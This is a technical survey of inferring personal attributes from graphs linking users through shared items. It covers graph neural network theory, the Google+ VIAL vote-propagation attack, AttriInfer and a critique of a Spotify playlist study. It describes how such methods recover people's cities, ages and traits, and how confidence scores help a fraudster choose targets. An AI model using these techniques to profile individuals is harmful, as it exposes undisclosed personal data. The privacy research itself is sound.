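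User-similarity graphs can be sparse after a builder prunes them, and the proofs above don't cover graphs with only a few links per node. In *Optimality of Message-Passing Architectures for Sparse Graphs*, Baranwal, Fountoulakis and Jagannath (2023) derived a rule for such graphs that weights each person's evidence by distance from the target. The rule reduces to an ordinary neural network that ignores the links when they carry little information, and to a plain average over the neighbourhood when they carry a lot. Between those extremes, it performs better than both methods.

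Plain averaging beats every method that ignores the graph when (2h − 1)² times the average number of links exceeds a threshold. Similarly, in the two-group calculation, the average of 16 neighbours' features is more accurate than the target's own feature only when h is above about 0.64. With 50 neighbours, an h of about 0.58 is enough.

### Depth and oversmoothing

Adding layers brings in data from more users, but each extra hop weakens the evidence. If a direct neighbour matches the target with probability 0.75, a neighbour's neighbour matches with probability 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625, and someone three hops away with probability 0.56.

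Baranwal (2026), in *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs*, found that one number determines whether the growing crowd makes up for this:

κ = (2h − 1)² × average number of links

If κ is below 1, each added layer helps less than the last, and the error soon stops changing. If κ is above 1, each layer multiplies the strength of the signal relative to the noise by about κ. With h = 0.75 and 16 links, κ is 4, so adding layers should help. For κ between 1 and 17, however, the evidence for this comes from simulations, because the proven error bound is too loose to be useful.

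In one simulation with κ = 0.65, the 2023 rule misclassified 27.4% of nodes when it used no layers, 22.2% with two layers and 23.7% with six. The error rose between two and six layers because the rule treats evidence from distant nodes as independent even when it arrives through the same intermediate node. Belief propagation, an exact calculation, kept improving. The 2023 rule is therefore exactly optimal only for direct neighbours.

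Adding layers doesn't help the network classify a user who has no links. If the average number of links is 3, about 5% of users in this model have none, and the network must classify them from their own features.

Plain averaging also causes oversmoothing, in which representations become more and more alike as layers are added. After ten steps, the five listeners' scores are all positive, between 0.01 and 0.20, so classifying by sign now wrongly places both Norwegians in Brazil. With more steps, every score would approach 2/15, or about 0.13.

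*A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains that averaging helps prediction by making members of the same group more alike, but hurts it by making the groups themselves more alike. Every layer, however deep the network, shrinks the gap between groups by the factor 2h − 1, where h is the share of links that join members of the same group. The variation within groups shrinks quickly only while each layer brings in new people. In a network of a million users with 16 links each, about five hops reach everyone, since 16⁵ is roughly a million. With h = 0.75, each later layer still halves the gap but has almost no variation left to remove.

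In a dense similarity graph, one layer can combine data from nearly all users. In the Flickr graph that linked everyone who shared a group, averaging over a user's neighbours would have been close to averaging over all the users in the study.

One common remedy mixes some of each node's original features back in at every layer. Wu, Chen and colleagues show that this slows the merging of the groups but also weakens the useful smoothing within them, so these networks still do best when shallow and sometimes do worse than plain convolution.

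Researchers disagree about how much oversmoothing contributes to the problems of deep GNNs. Kipf and Welling got their best results with two or three layers, and networks with more than seven were hard to train without extra connections that carry each layer's input forward. *Are We Measuring Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks Correctly?* (2025) reports that accuracy on real data often drops well before the usual measures of oversmoothing change. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (2025) attributes these problems to vanishing gradients, in which the error signal used to adjust the weights fades as it passes back through many layers. It cites a GNN that performed best with 448 layers.

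In *Oversmoothing, "Oversquashing", Heterophily, Long-Range, and more*, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica (2025) add that similar numbers are a problem only if a classifier can no longer tell the groups apart. Among the five listeners, all three Brazilians score above 0.15 after ten steps and both Norwegians score below 0.06, so a cut-off of 0.1 still sorts them perfectly, although a cut-off of zero fails.

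These criticisms convincingly explain why deep networks fail to train, but the benefit of depth is still limited. Once a network has enough layers to reach every user, adding more brings in no new users' data.

### Linked users who differ

The opposite of homophily is heterophily, where linked users tend to have different values. For two groups, the formula for the mean suggests that GNNs can still work on such graphs, though researchers long assumed they would fail. At h = 0.25, the neighbours' average has mean −0.25 instead of +0.25. A trained network can learn to reverse the sign, and accuracy is again about 82%, because neighbours who reliably differ from the target are as informative as those who reliably match.

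*Limits of message passing for node classification* (Rubin, Loomba and Jones, 2025) describes a "mid-homophily pitfall", in which classification is hardest at intermediate levels of homophily. The paper proves that the best graphs for a GNN consist of separate clusters, each containing either a single group or two groups whose members link only to the other group. Its algorithm, BRIDGE, rewires a graph to bring it closer to this form. It reached near-perfect accuracy on artificial graphs at every level of homophily, with significant but smaller improvements on real data. A party holding user data could therefore rewire the links that shared items produce before inferring attributes.

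Plain averaging can also lose information. If h is 0.25 and the target has two neighbours, her own feature is +0.5 on average and each neighbour's is −0.25, so the three sum to zero on average and the signal disappears, although both her record and her neighbours' records are informative. Averaging can also lose information under mild homophily. With h = 0.6 and 16 neighbours, averaging everyone equally gives 68% accuracy, slightly worse than the 69% from the target's own feature, while weighting the two sources properly gives 73%. This is a reason for COMBINE to treat a node's own representation separately from its neighbours', which the GCN's single average does not do.

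The number of links a node has can itself be informative. Arnaiz-Rodriguez and Errica describe a graph in which every link joins two different groups and all nodes have identical features, yet a single layer classifies every node correctly. The layer adds up the neighbours' features, and the totals differ because nodes in one group have more links than nodes in the other. In a similarity graph, people with long public playlists tend to have many links. If older listeners keep longer playlists, a network could use the number of links as a clue to age if it sums neighbours' features, but not if it averages them.

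An overall h also hides differences between individuals. Rubin and colleagues distinguish edge homophily, the share of all links that match, from node homophily, the average of each node's own share. These are 0.80 and 0.83 for the five listeners, but U1, U3 and U4 match all of their neighbours, while U5 matches only one of two. A model could therefore be accurate on average even if U5's neighbours gave it no information about U5's country.

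### Attention weights

A GCN calculates each neighbour's weight from the number of links the two nodes have. A graph attention network instead learns a small function that scores each pair of linked nodes from their representations, and softmax converts the scores of a node's neighbours into weights that add up to 1. Ideally, the network would then give U4, who lives in Norway like U5, more weight in U5's representation than U2, who doesn't.

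To do this, the network must infer from the features whether two users match. With m = 0.5 and s = 1, it can place each user in the right group 69% of the time, so it correctly infers whether two users match only 57% of the time. Assuming that every linked pair matches would be right 75% of the time when h = 0.75. If the features were much clearer, with m = 2, the network would be right about matches 96% of the time, but it could already infer the target's group from her own record with 98% accuracy. In this simple setting, attention therefore works best when the network has the least need for the neighbours' data.

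Theoretical work also suggests that attention does not always help. *Graph Attention is Not Always Beneficial* (2024) argues this using the contextual stochastic block model, and Baranwal notes earlier proofs that attention has limits when the groups are hard to tell apart. The builder can give attention more information by supplying details that the averaged features lack, such as which songs created a link.

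## Spreading votes over shared apps and friends: the Google+ study

*You are Who You Know and How You Behave* (Gong and Liu, 2016) introduced the vote distribution attack, or VIAL. It moves data along links in much the same way as the graph convolutional network, which Kipf and Welling introduced that year, but without a neural network. Gong and Liu extended the work in 2018. Later methods are more accurate, and Google closed Google+, the social network that supplied the data, to consumers in 2019. But VIAL learns no weights, so its predictions depend entirely on the people connected to the target, and a reader can trace every vote by hand.

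### The network and the three rules

VIAL starts from a user-item graph and adds a node for every attribute value, such as Chicago or Biology, and links between friends. Someone who reviewed an app has a link to the app's node, and someone whose profile mentions Chicago has a link to Chicago's. A target user has links to her friends and her apps but not to any city, and the task is to predict which city she should be linked to.

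At the start, the target holds as many votes as there are users in the network, and everybody else holds none. The method then repeats three steps. Each user first returns a fraction α of their votes to the target. They then divide the rest among three groups: friends, users who have reviewed an item they also reviewed (Gong and Liu call these behaviour-sharing neighbours), and users who disclose the same attribute value. Finally, each user adds up the votes they received and passes on that total in the next round.

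In the experiments, α was 0.1 and the three groups got equal shares of the votes. Because the target discloses nothing, half her votes go to friends and half to neighbours who share her behaviours. The third group lets one attribute serve as evidence for another. For example, votes that reach a Boeing employee move on to other Boeing employees, who may live in the same few cities.

After 20 rounds the votes have settled, and each user divides the votes they hold equally among the values they disclose. A user who lists two cities gives half to each. The method predicts the city with the most votes.

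### The weight of a shared item

Votes that travel through items follow a simple rule. A user divides them equally among her items, and each item divides what it receives equally among its users. With nᵤ for the number of items user u has and kᵢ for the number of users item i has, the share that u passes to x is

w(u→x) = (1/nᵤ) × Σ 1/kᵢ, summed over the shared items

LightGCN's two-step weight contains the same sum, so both methods discount popular items in the same way. LightGCN multiplies the sum by 1/√(nᵤ nₓ), while VIAL uses a factor that makes the shares u passes on add up to 1, including the share that returns to u.

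Suppose U1 is the target among the same five listeners. Half of her votes go through the hit song p, which all five have, so each listener gets 0.5/5 = 0.10. The other half go through song a, which U1, U2 and U3 have, so each of those three gets 0.5/3 = 0.17. U2 and U3 therefore receive 0.27 each, and U4 and U5 receive 0.10 each. If U2 and U3 disclose Brazil and U4 and U5 disclose Norway, the first round gives Brazil 0.53 and Norway 0.20. The hit song doesn't dominate the result, even without a threshold, because its votes are split among all five listeners.

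The weights are not symmetric. U2 has three songs and passes only 0.18 to U1, although U1 passes 0.27 to U2.

### Why some votes must return to the target

Suppose U1, who lives in Brazil, and U4, who lives in Norway, both hide their country, while U2 and U3 disclose Brazil and U5 discloses Norway. Suppose also that votes move only through songs, not through friends or shared attributes. If α is 0, the votes settle in proportion to the number of songs on each listener's list, which is 2, 3, 2, 2 and 3 for U1 to U5. Of every twelve votes, five end up with U2 and U3 and three with U5. The split is the same whether the votes start from U1 or U4, so the prediction is Brazil for both, which is wrong for U4.

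Gong and Liu proved that the same thing happens in any connected network. Each round is one step of a random walk, and how often a long enough walk visits each user depends on the network, not on where the walk began. If no votes are returned to the target in each round, VIAL therefore makes the same prediction for every target, a problem analogous to oversmoothing in graph neural networks.

Returning votes to the target keeps them nearby. With α = 0.5, Brazil still leads for U1, with 25% of the votes to Norway's 8%, and Norway now leads for U4, with 16% to Brazil's 14%. The remaining votes stay with U1 and U4, who disclose nothing. With α = 0.1, the method would still infer Brazil for U4, because votes spread through five people in a few rounds. In the real network, which was far larger, precision was stable for every setting above zero and dropped substantially at zero. At α = 1, though,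 every vote returns to the target, and the method can only guess at random.

### The people in the test

Gong and Liu took friendships and profiles from a 2011 snapshot of Google+ with 1,111,905 users and 5.3 million friendships, counting two users as friends only if each had added the other. They took reviews from Google Play, Google's shop for apps, films, books and music, and dropped items with fewer than five reviewers, which left 48,706 items and 3.6 million links between users and items. They then tried to predict three attributes, using only the most common values of each: 62 university majors, 78 employers and 70 cities.

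Only about 8% of users listed one of the 70 cities, 8.4% one of the majors and 3.1% one of the employers. Most of the people a target's votes reach first therefore listed none of the cities. They pass the votes on and so help determine which labelled users receive them.

For each of the 210 values, the researchers picked five random users who had that value and had reviewed at least five items. This gave about 1,050 test users per trial. They removed those users' disclosed attributes, predicted them, and averaged the results over ten trials.

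For 57% of test users, VIAL's top guess was a city they had lived in. It got the country right for 82%. Majors were the hardest attribute to infer, and cities were the easiest, perhaps because some apps are popular only in certain places or exist only in certain languages.

### What the other users' reviews added

The main figure of 57% comes from using friendships and reviews together. Gong and Liu also ran VIAL without the friendships and compared it with logistic regression on each user's own list of reviewed items. Logistic regression learns one weight per item and adds up the weights of the items a user reviewed, which makes it single-user inference.

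The study reports most of these results as gaps between methods. The precisions in the table are averages over the three attributes, reconstructed from those gaps, so each figure could be off by a few hundredths. Precision here is the share of test users for whom the top guess was right. The broad categories are 30 countries, six types of employer and five groups of majors.

| Method | Other data used at prediction | Exact values | Broad categories |
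|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing the most common value | none | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Logistic regression on own items | none | 0.15 | 0.43 |
| VIAL, items only | behaviour-sharing neighbours | 0.21 | 0.46 |
| Best friends-only method | friends | 0.36 | 0.58 |
| VIAL, items and friends | both | 0.43 | 0.67 |

The items-only version of VIAL had 0.06 higher precision than logistic regression for exact values. That is a large relative gain because logistic regression was so rarely right, but it means only about six more correct predictions per hundred targets. For broad categories the gain was 0.03, plausibly because logistic regression has more labelled examples of each value and can learn general patterns well. With 70 cities and few labelled users in each, it has little to learn from, and a handful of similar users may be better evidence.

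Even the 0.06 does not isolate what the neighbours' records contribute, because the two methods differ in more than whose data they use. VIAL learns no weights, and it passes votes between users who disclose the same attribute.

The result also contradicts Zheleva and Getoor's on Flickr, where linking people through shared groups did worse. The linking rule may explain the difference. On Flickr, each shared group counted fully, however large. VIAL divides an item's votes among all its reviewers, so an app with 10,000 reviewers links them all but adds almost nothing to any one person's total.

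Friends added much more than shared items did. Putting friendships back into VIAL raised precision by 0.22 for exact values and 0.21 for broad categories. VIAL beat the best friends-only method, a random walk over users and their attributes, by only 0.07 and 0.09. Most of VIAL's success therefore came from people who had chosen to connect with the target, so we can learn little from the 57% about what strangers' app reviews reveal by themselves.

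Logistic regression worked badly on a single long feature list combining the two kinds of data. For exact values, its precision was 0.17 below VIAL's and also below that of the friends-only walk. Someone with a dozen friends among a million users has a feature list that is nearly all zeros. Logistic regression can learn nothing about a friend who never appears in the labelled data, but a walk can continue through that friend to someone who is labelled.

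### An unusually exposed group

Only a third of the Google+ users had reviewed anything, and 86% of those had reviewed fewer than five items, so about one user in twenty met the test's requirement of at least five reviews. Precision rose with the number of reviews, so the test favoured VIAL. The typical user had no reviews and would have had no neighbours linked by shared behaviour.

Two other features of the test make it hard to apply the 57% to the public. First, every test user had lived in one of the 70 candidate cities. Any guess about a person who had lived in none of them would be wrong, and most people in the network listed no such city. Second, the test drew five users per city regardless of the city's size. This made it harder than a test on randomly drawn users, because guessing large cities gave no advantage. It is unclear which effect is larger.

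Gong and Liu call their results a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve, since they gave every link the same weight and an attacker could learn better weights. The bound holds for this group of test users, but not necessarily for Google+ users in general. The researchers warn that they had only one dataset and that it may not be representative.

### Choosing whom to predict

An attacker can choose to make predictions only for the users they are most confident about. To measure confidence, Gong and Liu divided a target's candidate cities into two clusters, those with many votes and those with few. The confidence score is the difference between the clusters' average votes. They used clusters rather than the top city's lead over the second because a person may have lived in several cities that all deserve many votes. Scoring by that lead worked slightly less well.

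Keeping only the most confident half of the test users raised precision for cities from 57% to over 92%. Since the two halves average to 57%, predictions for the other half must have been right only about 22% of the time. The confidence score can be computed without knowing the true answers, so whoever runs the method can tell in advance which predictions are likely to be right. This is more useful to a fraudster who needs only a few convincing emails and can ignore the uncertain half than to an advertiser who wants to reach everyone in a city.

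The half of users with the most confident predictions came from a test group in which everyone's true city was among the candidates. If the targets included people from other cities, some high-confidence predictions would be wrong, and the published figures don't show how many.

### From votes to graph convolution

Written for all users at once, one round of VIAL is

s⁽ⁱ⁾ = α e + (1 − α) Mᵀ s⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾

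where s lists every user's votes, e is the starting list with all the votes at the target, and row u of the table M holds the shares that u passes to each other user.

*Transforming PageRank into an Infinite-Depth Graph Neural Network* (2022) describes a GNN from 2018, called APPNP, with nearly the same rule:

H⁽ⁱ⁾ = α H⁽⁰⁾ + (1 − α) Â H⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾

H holds a row of numbers for each user, and Â is the normalised adjacency matrix from the graph convolutional network. The main difference is that VIAL sends votes out from one target, while APPNP brings other users' data in to every node at once.

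With fixed weights, sending votes out from the target gives the same result as passing attributes in to her. If H⁽⁰⁾ holds each user's disclosed attributes and M replaces Â, the target's row of H equals her vote totals up to a constant factor, because the fraction of votes that would travel from the target to U2 is exactly the weight with which U2's country travels back to her. Passing attributes inward takes far less computation when there are many targets, because one calculation serves them all, while VIAL needs a separate one for each.

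A GNN replaces the disclosed attributes in H⁽⁰⁾ with learned values. *Graph Convolutional Networks Meet with High Dimensionality Reduction* (2019) explains that APPNP first has a neural network predict each node's class from its own features, then spreads the predictions along the links. A neighbour who discloses no attributes therefore contributes a prediction based on her own apps or songs, whereas in VIAL she can only relay votes. A target with no links also gets a prediction from her own record, while VIAL has no basis for one.

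### AttriInfer and learned weights

Before GNNs became the dominant approach, *AttriInfer* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2017) fixed two weaknesses of VIAL and similar methods. VIAL makes no direct use of the fact that a labelled user does not have a particular value, and it handles targets one at a time. AttriInfer takes one value, such as having lived in Chicago, and estimates the probability that each target has it, handling all targets together. It treats the network as a Markov random field, a probability model in which whether a user has the value depends on whether their neighbours do. Jia and colleagues reported better accuracy and speed than earlier methods on a Google+ dataset of 5.7 million users. Gong and Liu replied in 2018 that AttriInfer, unlike VIAL, cannot use correlations between attributes, such as employer and city.

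AttriInfer's simplified calculation resembles the score table for the five listeners. Labelled users start at +1 for yes and −1 for no, and everyone else at 0. A user's score is then

pᵤ = qᵤ + Σ wᵤᵥ pᵥ, summed over the neighbours v

where q is the starting score and w the weight of the link. AttriInfer gave all links the same weight, even though some join people in the same city and others do not. Wang, Jia and Gong (2018), in *Graph-based Security and Privacy Analytics via Collective Classification with Joint Weight Learning*, instead updated the weights during the calculation, raising them for links whose two ends seemed to match and lowering them for links whose ends seemed to differ.

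They tested it on 50 Google+ cities using only friendships. They measured AUC, on which random guessing scores 0.5. A random walk starting from users known to have lived in the city scored 0.58, AttriInfer's calculation scored 0.66, and the version with learned weights scored 0.72. None of these methods is VIAL, and the test did not require users to have reviewed anything. The modest scores suggest that the task is much harder for ordinary users than for the group in VIAL's test, although AUC and precision are not directly comparable.

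GNNs improved accuracy less than one might expect. In *Semi-Supervised Node Classification on Graphs*, Wang, Jia and Gong (2020) tested a graph convolutional network on the Cora citation data, where it reached 82.3% against 80.9% for fixed-weight propagation. Their own method, which learned both the link weights and how strongly each pair of values tends to be linked, reached 83.3%. On Google+ it reached 77.9% against 74.1% for fixed weights, while the GNNs ran out of memory and produced no result. The learned weights on Google+ started almost equal but ended up averaging 0.57 for links between users with the same value and 0.24 for other links.

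A company with enough hardware can now get past that memory limit, as Meta has with a graph of hundreds of billions of edges. Simple graph convolution also removes much of the computation. But Wang and colleagues' results give reason to doubt that a GNN is better than well-weighted voting for friendship data with few user features. A GNN's advantage should be larger when every record has rich features of its own, as a playlist does.

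## Inferring attributes from shared songs: the Spotify playlist study

A playlist comes with a tempo, release year and genre for every song, while a Google+ review records little more than which app someone used. Cecconello and colleagues tested what a graph adds to playlist data. Their program, musicPIIrate (PII stands for personally identifiable information), predicts 15 attributes of Spotify users from their public playlists, with and without a graph that links playlists through shared songs. The version with a graph did best on nine of the 15, but the gains were small, and the experiment can't show how much of them came from other people's playlists.

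### 739 volunteers

The data come from Tricomi and colleagues, who ran an online survey from May to September 2022. They advertised it mainly in music groups on Reddit, Facebook and Telegram, and asked people for their Spotify ID and some facts about themselves. After filtering out unreliable answers, they had 739 users from 76 countries, aged 13 to 55, with 10,286 public playlists.

The survey covered seven demographic attributes, four habits and five personality traits. Cecconello and colleagues dropped one demographic attribute, living alone, because too few people fell into one of its two categories. The remaining attributes have coarse categories. Age has four groups, and country has ten, including an "other" group that combines 67 countries and holds a third of the users.

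Each playlist became a list of 111 numbers, including the songs' release years and popularity, Spotify's ratings of qualities such as danceability, the artists' follower counts, the share of songs in each of 30 genres, and the playlist's length. None of the numbers identifies a particular song or artist.

The number of playlists a person has helps indicate their age. Users aged 31 or more made up 11% of the sample but owned 19% of the playlists, or about 24 each, compared with about eight each for users aged 13 to 17.

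### From one playlist to everybody's

The simplest models in the study classify one playlist at a time, as the 2024 paper did. During training, each playlist gets its owner's label, so a 40-year-old's playlist of nursery rhymes counts as an example of what people over 30 listen to. To classify a target, the model makes a separate prediction from each of her playlists and averages the probabilities. It therefore cannot learn anything from the combination of playlists a person keeps.

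Set models take in all of one user's playlists and make one prediction for the user. A shared neural network first converts each playlist's 111 numbers into a new vector. The model then has to merge these vectors into one, although their number varies from user to user and their order means nothing. One option, pooling, uses fixed formulas: it puts the sum, the average and the maximum of the vectors side by side. The other is an architecture from *Deep Sets* (2017), which learns how to merge them:

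f(X) = ρ( Σ φ(x) ), summed over the elements x of the set X

A small neural network, φ, transforms each playlist's vector, and a second small network, ρ, turns the sum of the results into a prediction. The sum is the same in any order, so the prediction is too. According to the survey *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025), when the elements come from a countable collection, every function that doesn't depend on their order can be written this way.

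φ can preserve differences between playlists that averaging would hide. Suppose one listener has two playlists with 10% and 90% Portuguese-language songs, and another has two with 50% each. The average is 50% for both listeners. If φ turns each share x into the pair (x, x²), the pairs sum to (1.0, 0.82) for the first listener and (1.0, 0.50) for the second, so ρ can learn to treat them differently. If φ also outputs a constant 1 for every playlist, the sum includes the number of playlists, which is a clue to age.

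The graph models put all 10,286 playlists into one graph. They replace the first neural network with simple graph convolution, then merge the results for each user separately, again by pooling or Deep Sets. Only the 111 features pass along the links, not other users' ages or countries.

The formula for the edges contains an error. It links two playlists if they share at least τ songs, but the experiments set τ to 0, which would link every pair. One step of graph convolution would then give every playlist the same vector, and the model could distinguish users only by how many playlists they have. But according to the text, linked playlists must share at least one song, and the results fit that reading. For instance, the graph model predicted neuroticism better than chance even though the three neuroticism groups have almost the same number of playlists per person.

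One shared song is a loose rule all the same, because nothing in it discounts hits.

### How to read the scores

Cecconello and colleagues divided the users into five groups of about 148, trained on four groups and tested on the fifth, and repeated this until each group had served as the test. They kept all of a person's playlists in the same group so that a model couldn't learn a user's age from some of her playlists and then recognise her style in the others. Because neural networks start from random weights, they trained each model ten times for each test group and averaged the results.

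The 2026 study measured macro F1. For one category, F1 combines precision with recall, the share of the category's members that the model finds, and is high only if both are high. Macro F1 is the plain average over the categories, so rare ones count as much as common ones. The 2024 paper used weighted F1, which counts common categories more, so its scores look better. Its best model reached a weighted F1 of 0.71 for gender, while the best 2026 model reached a macro F1 of 0.50 on the same people. About 30 users chose "other" as their gender, and that category makes up a third of the macro score, so a model that never predicts "other" cannot get above 0.67.

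Rare categories also make the score unstable. Brazil accounts for 3% of the sample, or four or five people in each test group. If a model goes from finding none of four Brazilians to finding one, without labeling anyone else as Brazilian, the F1 for Brazil rises from 0 to 0.4 and the macro score for that test group rises by 0.04.

The study's random baseline is too easy to beat. Its scores match those of a guesser who gives everyone the same answer, often a rare one. On openness, for example, it scores 0.04, the macro F1 from labeling everyone "low" when only 7% of users are in that group. A fairer baseline would guess categories at random in proportion to how common they are. With C categories, its macro F1 would be about 1/C, and no method that ignores the playlists can expect to do better on a large sample.

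### Scores by attribute

The table gives macro F1 for the ten attributes on which all the models can be compared. "Blind guess" is 1/C. The one-playlist column gives the best score from five models for each attribute, which slightly inflates its scores.

| Attribute | Random baseline | Blind guess | One playlist | Set, pooling | Set, Deep Sets | Graph, pooling | Graph, Deep Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
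| Country | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Alcohol | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Smoking | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Sport | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Premium account | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.47 |
| Openness | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
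| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Agreeableness | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Neuroticism | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

The graph model with Deep Sets scored highest on country, alcohol, conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism. It also scored highest on four demographic attributes, with 0.38 for age (versus 0.25 for guessing), 0.38 for economic status (versus 0.33), 0.50 for gender (versus 0.33) and 0.60 for relationship status (versus 0.50). The set model with Deep Sets was best on sport, though no model did much better than guessing there. Single-playlist models scored highest on the remaining five attributes: occupation, smoking, premium account, openness and agreeableness.

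These scores are modest. Even for country, the attribute one would most expect songs to reveal, the best model scored only 0.18. Someone using it to pick out the Brazilians in a list of strangers would be wrong far more often than right.

The graph model scored lower than a blind guess when predicting premium account status, openness and agreeableness. Set and graph models get one training example per person, so they had fewer than 600 in each round, while the simpler models had several thousand playlists. The low-openness group had only about 50 people, which may be too few to learn from. The premium result is more surprising because subscribers had about 16 playlists each and non-subscribers about seven. A Deep Sets model can use that difference directly, but it still scored lower than a random forest that classified one playlist at a time.

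### The significance test

Cecconello and colleagues used a Friedman test to check whether the graph model's lead could be luck. The test ranks the models on each attribute and measures whether some rank higher more consistently than expected by chance. They then compared the models in pairs, correcting for the number of comparisons. The graph model with Deep Sets had the best average rank, and its lead over every other model was significant at the 0.05 level.

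A test on ranks measures how often a model beats the others but ignores the size of the difference. Over the ten attributes in the table, the graph model averages 0.40 and the small neural network that classifies single playlists averages 0.39. The graph model did better on six attributes, tied on one and did worse on three, but its losses on openness, agreeableness and premium account cancelled nearly all of its gains.

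The test is also less reliable than it seems. Cecconello and colleagues chose it because the 15 attributes come from the same people and playlists, which breaks the independence assumption of other tests. But the usual Friedman test also assumes that its rows, here the attributes, are independent. If the graph model happens to suit these 739 people, it will tend to do well on several attributes at once.

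The published error margins help little. If a model is right for 44% of people, its score on a test group of 148 should vary by about 0.04 depending on who happens to be in the group. The margins for the one-playlist models are mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, as expected. But for neuroticism, the graph model's margin is 0.01 and the set model's rounds to zero. Cecconello and colleagues describe these margins as differences between the five groups of users, but they look more like differences between repeated training runs.

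A rough calculation helps show which gaps to trust. If exactly one of two models is right for 30% of the 739 users, chance alone would typically shift the gap between their accuracies by about 0.02. Macro F1 is noisier than accuracy when categories are rare. The gap of 0.09 for alcohol is well above 0.02, but the gaps of 0.03 for country and 0.04 for neuroticism are not far above it.

### What the graph added, and where it came from

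The difference between the two Deep Sets models is the natural measure of what the graph adds. With the graph, the score rose from 0.15 to 0.18 for country, from 0.40 to 0.44 for neuroticism and from 0.50 to 0.59 for alcohol, but fell from 0.35 to 0.34 for sport. The average gain over the ten attributes was just under 0.03.

With pooling, adding the graph slightly lowered the average score. The score fell on six attributes, stayed the same on one and rose on three. Cecconello and colleagues conclude that graph convolution and Deep Sets complement each other and that neither is enough alone. They may be right, but they also searched different settings for the two graph models (three or four rounds of graph convolution with Deep Sets, one to three with pooling), so the number of rounds may explain part of the contrast. Country is the most convincing case for the graph, because its score rose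 by 0.03 with both methods and there is good reason to expect people who share songs to live in the same country.

Even the gain with Deep Sets does not measure cross-user inference, mainly because the graph also links playlists by the same person. A listener with 14 playlists has 91 pairs that the graph could link, and people often put a favourite song on several lists. Suppose two of her playlists have 20% and 60% Portuguese-language songs, and φ outputs 1 for any playlist above 50% and 0 otherwise. Without the graph, the outputs add up to 1. If the two playlists share a song and have no other links, graph convolution averages them to 40% each, and the total is 0. The prediction can therefore change without any data from other people.

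Smoothing over a person's own playlists could help by reducing the noise from short ones, or hurt by erasing differences between playlists that Deep Sets is good at using. The gain of 0.03 therefore isn't an upper limit on what strangers' playlists contribute. If links within a user lower the score, links between users may have raised it by more than that.

Two other differences muddy the comparison:

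- The set model puts a playlist's features through several nonlinear layers before merging, and the graph model uses a linear graph convolution in their place. The models would differ in this respect even if the graph had no edges.
- The graph model's training is transductive, so the test users' playlists help to set its weights, while the set model receives those playlists only at the test. Part of the gain could come from this head start.

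The 111 features leave out which songs a playlist contains, and the graph restores some of that information. Two playlists with the same Brazilian song exchange features, so each picks up some information about that song's listeners. A set model that included songs or artists among its features might do as well or better without any links, as group memberships did on Flickr.

The study does contain one test of cross-user inference without same-user links, though probably by accident. One of the five one-playlist models is k-nearest neighbours, which finds the three, five or seven labelled playlists with the most similar features and predicts the target's attribute by a vote among their labels. All of a target's playlists are in the test group, so these neighbours always belong to other users. The model averages 0.38 over the ten attributes, against 0.39 for logistic regression, which applies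 a general rule instead of looking up similar playlists. Using the neighbours' labels this way therefore gave no improvement, but the model matches playlists by summary features, not by shared songs, so the result is little evidence about the graph.

### The missing control

The standard way to find out what a graph contributes is to change or remove its edges. Bechler-Speicher, Finkelshtein and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that every graph experiment should report a model that uses only the node features. The Spotify study reports one. Coupette, Wayland and colleagues (2025), in *No Metric to Rule Them All*, go further and train the same network on the real graph, a graph with no edges, a graph with every possible edge and a graph with random edges.

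In such tests, the real graph often does no better than an altered one. Coupette and colleagues applied theirs to 13 popular datasets, and only three gave the results expected if both the links and the features mattered. On a dataset of enzymes, the network did better with no edges. On a dataset of larger proteins, random edges beat the real ones. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues replaced the bonds between atoms in molecules with a fixed, regular pattern unrelated to chemistry, and in five of nine comparisons it did as well as the real bonds or better. In all these cases the task was to classify whole graphs, not people within a graph, so the results don't predict what would happen with playlists. But they show that a network can gain from edges that carry no information about the task, so comparing a graph model with a set model isn't enough to show that the links are informative.

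For the playlists, the controls would need to treat the two kinds of edge separately. Keeping the graph model and its settings the same, one would train it on four graphs:

- No edges, so that each playlist keeps its own features. This replaces the set model as the baseline and removes the difference between the encoders.
- Only edges between playlists of the same user.
- Only edges between playlists of different users.
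- All edges, as in the published study.

The gain from the second graph to the fourth measures how much strangers' playlists add once the model has combined the target's own. If it is close to zero, the published advantage comes from better use of each person's own data, and Cecconello and colleagues have built a good single-user predictor. The third graph would show whether strangers' playlists help at all without same-user links.

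A fifth graph would keep the same-user edges and randomly swap the ends of the cross-user edges, so that every playlist keeps its number of links. That number may itself help predict an attribute such as age. If the score does not drop after the rewiring, the cross-user edges helped through the number of links or some side effect of averaging, not through which strangers they connected.

Deleting a random sample of the edges would be too weak a test, because a listener could lose half her links to other Brazilians and still have the rest. In experiments on artificial data, *Informed, but Not Always Improved* (2025) found that accuracy fell faster when nodes were cut off completely than when edges were removed at random, because random removal usually leaves some paths inside each cluster.

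One can also delete the cross-user edges after training, with the weights fixed. A change in the predictions would show that the model uses other users' data to infer the target's attributes. But a drop in accuracy wouldn't prove that the strangers' data are needed, since a model trained without those edges might do just as well from the target's own playlists. Retraining without the edges would test whether those data are needed, so a complete test would report both results.

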